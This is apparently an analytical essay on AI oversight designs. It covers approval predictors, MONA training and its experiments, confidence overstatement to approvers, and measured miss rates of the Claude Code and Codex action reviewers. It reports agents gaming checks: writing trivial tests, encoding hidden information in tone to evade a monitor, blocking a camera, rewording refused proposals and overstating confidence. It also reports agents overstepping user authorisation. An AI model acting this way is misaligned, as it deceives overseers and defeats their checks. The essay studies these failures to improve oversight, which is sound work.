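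If the overseer types her decision into a message, the predictor's age matters less. A model whose training ended on Monday can still process a message from Tuesday. Given her message, it might predict a rating of 0.03 for deletion. The outcome then depends on where the message goes.

| Where Tuesday's decision is recorded | Approval-directed agent with a built-in predictor | Planner that queries a separate service |
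|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Deletes the projects | Deletes the projects |
| In a message to the agent or planner | Keeps them, if the predictor reads the message | Keeps them, if the planner obeys the message or includes it in the query |
| In an early update to the predictor | Keeps them | Keeps them, unless the planner reuses Monday's answer |

The built-in predictor has a small advantage here because the message can get lost in fewer places. But an approval-directed agent can also query a remote predictor, and would then need to pass on the same information. The service has an advantage if the owner uses several agents, since one early update can correct the answers they all receive.

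Either system could also allow for the age of its information. Suppose she has a 2% chance each day of reversing a decision like this. One day after the update, the expected rating for deletion is 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 0.90. After eight days, the chance that Monday's decision still stands is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and the expected rating for deletion has fallen to 0.79, below the 0.80 for asking first. This adjustment would protect her from a month-old predictor, but it does little on Tuesday, when the information is a day old and almost always still correct. The planner would still delete the projects, and the approval-directed agent would score deletion about the same as clearing the temporary files.

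More frequent updates would shorten how long the predictor can be out of date, but they couldn't capture a decision she hadn't told anyone about. Christiano's advice to consult the real overseer in some high-stakes cases, even when the agent is confident, covers this case. If the operating system required her to confirm every permanent deletion of her work before carrying it out, she would see the request on Tuesday afternoon and refuse it, whichever design had produced it.

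## What happens when a system optimises for predicted approval

Even an up-to-date predictor will rate some actions too highly. The harm from these mistakes depends on how the system uses the ratings, because searching for the highest-rated action also tends to find the largest mistakes.

### Choosing the highest score

As a hypothetical example, suppose the overseer's true approval is normally distributed across the available actions, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an approval of 0 is average. The predictor's error has the same distribution and is independent of her approval. The score is her true approval plus the error, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

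Because approval and error vary equally, each makes up half of a score on average. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 actions has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5, of which about 1.8 is error. With 10,000 actions, the highest score is typically 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected error rises to 2.7.

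If the predictor only vetoes actions that score below 1, and a planner proposes actions without seeing any scores, about 24% of the proposals pass. Their average score is 1.8, so their expected error is about 0.9. The expected error stays the same however many actions the planner proposes, because the predictor scores each one separately.

| How the system chooses | Expected score | Expected error | Expected true approval |
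|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 100 actions | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Highest score of 10,000 actions | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Any action that passes a veto at 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The search produces a larger error than the veto, but the overseer would still prefer its results. About 1% of the actions that win a search over 100 are worse than average in her true opinion, compared with about 12% of the actions that pass the veto. She would be wrong to believe the winner's score, however, because it is twice as high as her true opinion of the action.

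This comparison depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that one action in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. No action's true approval is likely to exceed 4, so the winner in a search over 10,000 actions is the one with the largest error. The overseer would on average consider it mediocre. The veto's expected error would also exceed 0.9, but it still wouldn't grow with the number of proposals.

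The veto does worse if the planner's goal conflicts with what the overseer wants. If the planner favours drastic deletions whose true approval averages −1, only 8% of its proposals pass, and those have an expected error of 1.3.

The planner may also learn from refusals. An action with a true approval of −1 passes only if the predictor's error is above 2, which has a 2.3% chance. If each rewording of the proposal produces an independent error, a planner that tries 100 wordings has a 90% chance of getting the action through. A planner that learns which words lower the predicted approval may need only a few attempts. Developers can limit resubmissions or send repeatedly refused proposals to the overseer.

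A system that ranks actions can also search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which the system aims to do fairly well instead of as well as possible, for example by picking at random from the top 10% of actions. In the illustration with normal distributions, this would give an expected error of about 1.2, whether the list held 100 actions or 10,000. *MONA* notes that it is difficult to know which fraction is safe.

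Training a policy on a predictor's ratings is also a search, and it may cover far more behaviour than any list. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with reward models, which are learned predictors of human ratings. According to Heath's summary in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), harder training against the reward model at first improved the policy on a separate "gold-standard" measure, then made it worse. The errors of real reward models must therefore be more harmful than those in the normal illustration, where true approval never falls as the search widens.

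Developers often limit over-optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a policy for moving far from its original behaviour. But distance from the original behaviour is a poor measure of danger, because changing one folder name in a delete command can be disastrous.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Some rating errors are caused by the agent itself. Suppose an agent can either tidy the disk, which the overseer would rate 0.9, or tamper with the rating program, which she would rate 0.1. Tampering makes the program record her next rating as 1.0, whatever she enters. If the agent is rated after it acts, tidying gets 0.9 and tampering gets 1.0, so training makes tampering more common.

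In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled approval. The agent takes one action but asks for a rating of another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose the agent currently tampers half the time, and tampering changes whatever rating it receives to 1.0. The rating for tidying is then its true value of 0.9 half the time and 1.0 the other half, for an average of 0.95. The rating for tampering averages (0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.55. Tidying now has the higher average, so training favours it.

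The method works here because tampering raises both ratings alike. If the agent instead altered the program to give tampering 1.0 and everything else 0, the average for tidying would fall to 0.45, and tampering would again have the higher average.

### Reward hacking over several steps

Decoupled approval removes the benefit of corrupting a rating. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), which removes the benefit of preparing for later ratings.

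Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In single-step reward hacking, an undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. This can be much harder to detect, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

Let I(*s*, *a*) be the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let A(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training methods have these objectives:

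- Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise I(*s*, *a*) plus the expected sum of all later rewards.
- MONA: maximise I(*s*, *a*) + A(*s*, *a*).

The agent can still learn to take a step whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why the step is useful. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with one of the researchers, describes the standard for actions as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

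Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* uses a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths pass through every later situation. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present choice, so only the paths to the immediate reward and the overseer's approval remain.

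In a hypothetical example, developers train an agent to make money, and it discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner checks outgoing code, and ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Compression helps only because of the money that comes later. An overseer who sees no reason to compress the code gives no extra approval for it, so MONA doesn't teach the trick, even if the overseer has never thought of it.

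MONA fits both designs in this comparison, because the approval can come from a separate predictor that the developer uses to train an approval-directed policy. This is one of the four ways described earlier of connecting a predictor. The MONA paper credits Christiano's 2014 proposal with "a similar conceptual target".

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings they built to reward multi-step hacking. Both methods received the same step-by-step feedback in the two settings that used language models.

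In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating. Asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but the MONA agents did better on thorough tests that neither had seen. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle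 ways.

In the loan setting, an agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

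The MONA agents reached roughly that limit, and the ordinary agents exceeded it while avoiding almost all penalties. The ordinary agents had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One, for example, described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant, who was labelled for rejection, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, scores fell sharply for the ordinary agents but not for the MONA agents.

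The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn two points instead of one. The approval values were calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended, with different amounts of noise added. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, agents needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons they still did it well without blocking the camera.

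Using the researchers' released data, Heath reports that in the neural-network version, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. In another test, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives, rather than merely keeping it from discovering the hack.

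The MONA paper also describes an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents only experimented with it and then went back to competing, so the experiment did not test MONA.

### Approval based on what happened

MONA requires the overseer to predict an action's usefulness without observing its results. The researchers tested a tempting alternative in the loan setting. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the copy's reward as the approval for the summary. The copy never changed, so the agent could not coordinate with a later version of itself.

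The hacking still returned. The agent learned which tone in its summary would lead the copy to accept or reject an applicant, and so conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone. The summary earned approval for the decision it led to, although an honest overseer would have rejected the method.

*MONA* orders ways of forming approval by how much they depend on results. At the safest end, the overseer considers how she would finish the task herself and approves actions that would help her. This limits the agent to plans she could carry out. The researchers generally prefer that she estimate how useful an action is, assuming the agent will continue the task, because judging a plan is easier than making one. At the other end, she watches the whole task and calculates approval from the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

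An overseer who asks a better forecaster for help is somewhere in between. In the loan setting, she might consult a prediction market. A trader who spots the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. The same could happen with Drexler's separate forecasting model if it reported only the expected result.

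### What MONA leaves to the overseer

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. The coding agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The researchers would combine MONA with better oversight of individual actions and make each step small enough to judge accurately, so the earlier question of what counts as one action matters here too.

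The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action. If it explains the action before the overseer rates it, she learns more, but the agent has a reason to make the explanation persuasive rather than accurate. Letting the overseer see results before she rates an action can reduce some single-step hacks, since flattering advice looks worse after the user has followed it. The researchers argue against this because it can bring multi-step hacks back.

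MONA can also reduce an agent's performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved of it. In theory, MONA need not reduce performance at all, since an overseer with perfect foresight would lead the agent to the best policy. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

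### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, mainly because he doubted its usefulness. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary training, the overseer can wait and reward the agent for a favourable reply, and the training algorithm works out which earlier actions deserve credit. With myopic training, she must judge the email before the reply arrives. Ngo thought she would usually do this by imagining the outcome and deciding how good it was, in which case she might as well wait and judge the real outcome.

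Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, replied that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a century before rating it. He didn't want to leave that prediction to an agent whose idea of a good outcome might be wrong. He also expected overseers to have help from other AI systems, which could make them more capable than the agent they were training.

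Ngo also pointed out that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable. If M(*s*, *a*) is the correct approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows, a designer can set the ordinary reward to M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s*′, *a*′), where γ is the discount on future rewards and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. For example, if the correct approval is 0.9 for an action and 0.8 for the best next action, and γ is 1, the reward is 0.1. Adding the 0.8 still to come gives 0.9, the original approval. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would therefore make the same choices as an approval-directed one.

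Shah accepted this but thought the two kinds of feedback differ when they are slightly wrong. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for points drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A person rating its moves would not have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person giving rewards could have stopped it too. He also argued that an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries will teach the agent to acquire power, since power helps it gather berries. Shah expected the overseer to disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world, but that depends on her recognising the attempt from a single step.

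Shah suggested that the overseer could watch everything the agent did before rating each action. Ngo replied that if the first *n* actions had manipulated the overseer into misjudging the result, the overseer would approve of all of them, and the agent would learn the manipulation. The loan experiment supports Ngo on this point, and MONA's rule against using observed results follows from the same concern.

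The experiments don't answer his objection about usefulness. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers obtained the approval by first solving the task correctly, which an overseer of a difficult task cannot do. The language-model settings needed less foresight, but each task had only two steps. Shah and Ngo did agree that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. An agent might learn to plan ahead for other reasons, or learn the first half of a multi-step hack because that half happened to earn approval by itself.

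### Learned approval

A practical system would have to learn approval from examples. In March 2026, the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. He trained one model to predict the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it was part of the hack. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second. An action rated 70% likely to be intended and 20% likely to be part of the hack would earn 0.5.

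Heath saw no reward hacking in his best run with learned approval, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to be able to block a camera first, so the run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and equally weak evidence that it is useless. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training and presents the runs as a pilot. A full-length run would show whether the agent starts to exploit the approval models' errors once it becomes competent, as Gao and colleagues' result suggests it might.

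### Overstating confidence to an approver

An agent that must ask a separate approver for permission can influence the answer through what it reports. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that states how confident it is that an action will succeed. The approver lets it act if the stated confidence reaches a threshold. The agent is rewarded for acting and penalised in proportion to the square of the error in its stated confidence.

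Let *p* be the true chance of success, *t* the threshold, and *b* the benefit of approval divided by the weight on accuracy. An agent whose true confidence is below the threshold gains by claiming exactly *t* whenever *b* is greater than (*t* − *p*)².

For example, a planner wants to delete some old projects, the approver requires 80% confidence that a backup exists, and *b* is 0.01. If the planner's true confidence is 73%, the penalty for claiming 80% is 0.07² = 0.0049, which is less than *b*, so the planner gains by overstating. At 65%, the penalty would be 0.0225, so the planner does better to report honestly and accept the refusal. The approver will therefore approve every deletion with a true confidence above 70%.

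The overseer can correct for this by raising the threshold to 90%. Planners whose true confidence is at least 80% will then gain by claiming 90%, and the others will not. She therefore approves the right deletions, although many of the reports are false. This correction fails if *b* exceeds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, because some planners below 80% will then gain even by claiming certainty.

These results rest on several assumptions:

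- The agent knows its true chance of success, and the approver doesn't.
- Some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold.
- Each decision stands alone, and the agent misreports its confidence rather than switching to a safer action.
- For the corrected threshold, approval is worth the same for every action below the threshold.

Training that rewards both accuracy and approval can push an agent's reported confidence upwards, even if the agent doesn't understand any of this or intend to deceive. The broader "trilemma" is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without help at the same time. This follows almost directly from the assumption that some useful actions deserve less confidence than the threshold requires. The formulas are more informative because they show how much misreporting to expect.

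Overstatement is also slow to detect, and few users would let an agent repeat an action such as deleting a project often enough to detect it. Under the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 results are enough to detect a 10-point overstatement with a 5% chance of either kind of error. A 5-point overstatement takes about four times as many.

Their experiment used 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. A small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answered each question up to 32 times, and a selection rule kept the answer that scored highest on accurate confidence plus a bonus for passing the threshold. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because when they asked it to state its confidence, it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers.

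With no bonus for passing a confidence threshold of 0.7, choosing among 32 answers halved the average squared error in confidence. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's true accuracy was below 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 19% without selection. Two other open models showed the same pattern. Because the selection rule directly rewarded passing the threshold, the experiment confirms the effect of such pressure but doesn't show how strongly ordinary training applies it.

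One remedy that Lovén and colleagues propose is a separate critic that estimates the chance of success and is scored only on accuracy. The critic gains nothing when the action goes ahead, so it has no incentive to overstate that chance. Drexler's service is meant to have the same incentive. However, the critic also needs the information that the acting agent has. If it must rely on the planner's statement that a backup exists, a false statement can still inflate its estimate. Their other remedy is to pass actions below the threshold to a trusted person or a more capable system, which is similar to consulting the overseer.

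### Which failures each design inherits

An approval-directed agent that ranks actions is fully exposed to selection on errors, and ranking more actions makes this worse if large errors are common. It is also exposed to single-step hacks, which require only one misjudged action. It has no incentive to prepare multi-step hacks if it counts only the present rating and that rating doesn't reflect observed results. The version of Christiano's agent that learns from examples can lose this protection, because the overseer can enter ratings at any time, including after she has seen the results. If the agent's rating model examines each action directly, the agent has no separate approver to mislead about its confidence.

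A fixed approval-predicting service used as a veto mostly avoids selecting for prediction errors, provided that the planner cannot keep rewording its proposals. But a planner that benefits from approval will overstate its confidence, which makes the service's predictions overconfident too. The service also doesn't stop a planner with a longer-term goal from hacking in several steps. For example, the planner could get approval on Monday to move an index of the old projects, then on Tuesday describe the projects as files that no index mentions. Each description is true, so the service might approve both actions. It would need a record of Monday's action to catch this.

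If the developer trains the planner on the service's ratings, the planner can learn to exploit the service's errors just as an approval-directed agent would. Training the planner with MONA would remove the incentive to prepare Tuesday's request on Monday, but a single misleading description could still earn a high rating.

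## How separate approval reviewers perform in coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are the closest working examples of Drexler's approval-predicting service. In both, the software around the agent sends some of the agent's actions to a separate reviewer before they run, so the agent cannot skip the review the way a planner could skip querying the service.

Both reviewers return decisions instead of ratings and apply a safety policy, so a reviewer may block an action even when it correctly infers that the user wants it.

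### How auto mode reviews an action

Many actions in auto mode never reach the reviewer. In the version that Anthropic released in March 2026, searches and other read-only actions run automatically. Edits to files inside the project folder also run automatically, because users can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. The reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

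The review has two stages. In the first, a model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it clears the action, the action runs. Only flagged actions go to the slower second stage, where the model gets the same material again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent proposes to run. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because they might lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

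Anthropic's engineers tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs on real overeager actions, in which the agent had tried to help but went beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer did worse when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Users and companies can add their own policy to the reviewer's prompt in ordinary English. Anthropic's later documentation lists four slots for this. One describes the environment, such as which code repositories and storage the company trusts. The others hold hard-deny rules, soft-deny rules and an allow list of exceptions. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says. Soft-deny rules block it unless an exception applies or the user asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch"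 authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

Most users will probably keep the default rules, which the vendor can change. In March, the programmer Willison (2026) published some of these rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, including one against pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. Later documentation says auto mode allows such pushes. Users who never opened the settings now have a more permissive reviewer, even if they disapprove of the change.

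### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Anthropic measured these rates on real tool calls by its staff, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

| Test set | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
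| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, but it more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may miss a larger share of those.

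Even with a low false-alarm rate, most blocks may be mistakes, because unacceptable actions are rare. Suppose 10,000 actions include 10 unacceptable ones. At these rates the reviewer would block about 8 of them and about 40 acceptable actions, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical session had 26 calls. False alarms disrupt users little, however, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

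In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had mistaken something the user said for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The engineers tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that didn't cause too many other errors.

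These are failures of approval prediction because the reviewer understood what the command would do but misjudged what the user would think of it. In the full-disk example, the reviewer would make the same mistake if the owner said "free some space" and allowed the agent to delete one temporary folder, and the reviewer concluded that the agent could delete her old projects too.

### OpenAI's reviewer

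Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent in Auto-review for a reason similar to Drexler's. They argue that training the main agent to finish the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision separately.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's reviewer does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it typically sees the agent's visible updates and the results of relevant tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The reviewer can therefore check where the agent found the name of a file it wants to delete. But the agent's explanations may persuade the reviewer, and hostile text from a web page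 may reach it.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions described at the start, Auto-review reviewed the 720 that reached outside the sandbox. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and the user's sandbox settings.

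The reviewer approved 99.1% of a larger sample of internal requests, so it seldom gets in the way. That rate doesn't measure how many of the approvals were right. The researchers also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 90.3% of these and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, so the two rates don't show which reviewer is better.

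An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested both products on the same cases in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and published. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, in which the agent reads hostile text designed to take over its behaviour. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference came from the agents. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas auto mode had almost none to prevent. The firm had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

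Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers no guarantees. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox, so if the only copy of the owner's old projects is there, the agent can delete them without any check. A reviewer of this kind doesn't reliably protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. According to OpenAI, the reviewer may deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. In that case the reviewer is enforcing the judgement of whoever wrote the policy, who may be the user's employer, rather than predicting the user's approval, which she has already given.

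### People doing the same job

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers compared them with auto mode on the same dangerous commands. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, so readers can calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
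|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

A gap this large would probably remain after correcting for many possible faults in the study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer guarding her own company's database would surely refuse more often than they did, but she would have to refuse more than six times as often to match auto mode.

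The choice of commands is a more serious weakness. All of them were plainly dangerous, so a reviewer that recognises danger but misreads consent should still do well. A person who remembers exactly what she asked for might do better than the reviewer when an ordinary-looking command goes slightly beyond her request. Anthropic's published results also don't include how many harmless commands each side blocked in the study.

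The company's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may do different kinds of work from those who use auto mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

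### A stress test of consent

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests whose limits an agent could easily overstep. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how precise they were, how many items they might cover and how risky the affected system was. A fixed rule determined what the user had authorised in each prompt. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered the user's job but not someone else's with almost the same name.

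The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A Claude Opus model judged whether each action stayed within the authorisation, and a human checker agreed with its judgement on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that went to the reviewer | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
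| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

Edits inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through without review, made up 36.8% of the actions. Ji and colleagues had put files there that recorded the state of the simulated system. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the record instead, with the same effect. It wasn't trying to avoid the reviewer. On this task auto mode missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions. Editing a local record wouldn't delete anything in many real systems, but some projects contain files that control live services.

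Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where the agent had overstepped noticeably enough for somebody to object. In the stress test, authorised and unauthorised items were side by side, and an action counted as unauthorised if it affected even one wrong item. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for two-thirds of the misses. Without it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%.

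The remaining misses are still hard to dismiss because two of the tasks closely resemble examples Anthropic's engineers gave of what auto mode blocks. One was a vague request to clean up old branches, and the other was "cancel my job", where the agent picks a job with a similar name. In the stress test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations.

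Auto mode was stricter when the prompt concerned a high-risk system, but it wasn't much better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

These figures come from one agent on artificial tasks in April 2026, with one run per prompt, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The test had no human reviewers for comparison, and people who approve almost everything would have missed most of these actions too.

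### Missing context

In the stress test, the reviewer often lacked the information it needed. It could identify a job as somebody else's only by reading the list of jobs, but Claude Code removes such results before the review. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge this drawback. If a user never mentioned a particular job number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the agent had too little context about the user's environment.

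Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts directly, which is safer than relying on the agent's account of them. The reviewer now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, as well as whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

The changes followed a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Better information evidently helps, although the attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour and the figures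 provide little evidence about misread consent.

Missing context also causes false alarms. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the reviewer lacks information about it, for example because nobody has listed the company's own server as trusted. The user can add a description, or have Claude Code draft one from the project and recent commands. The user then has to keep the description current. Otherwise, the reviewer will still treat a server as trusted after the company has sold it, which is a version of the stale-approval problem.

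### Errors that every component shares

A separate reviewer can serve many agents, so one mistake may affect all of them. Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents, and its engineers often write "clean up the PR". If the reviewer treats this phrase as permission to force-push, it can wrongly approve force-pushes by every agent. If 200 engineers each reviewed their own agent, they would also make mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one.

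Adding another reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. When an action needs approval from two reviewers that each miss 17% of unacceptable actions, the pair will miss 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17) if their errors are independent, but still 17% if they make the same errors.

Section 20 of Drexler's report recommends using systems that differ from one another to make collusion less likely. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions. He would also give each system only the information it needs for its task. Drexler was worried about deception, but the same precautions should also reduce honest errors, since systems with different training are less likely to misread the same phrase.

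The products of 2026 follow only part of this advice. Auto mode gives its reviewer different information from the agent, but both are Claude models. Codex also reviews Codex. The auto mode reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable, the agent's own model usually reviews instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Models from different companies may not provide much diversity. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models as reviewers on 720 code patches, half of which had failed their tests. Each reviewer estimated the chance that a patch would fail, and the researchers combined its estimates with those of a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For three of the reviewers, the combination was no more accurate than Gemini alone. For the strongest, GPT-5.5 in Codex, the combination reduced the average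 squared error from 0.2216 to 0.2199, which may be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25, so none of the models' estimates were very informative.

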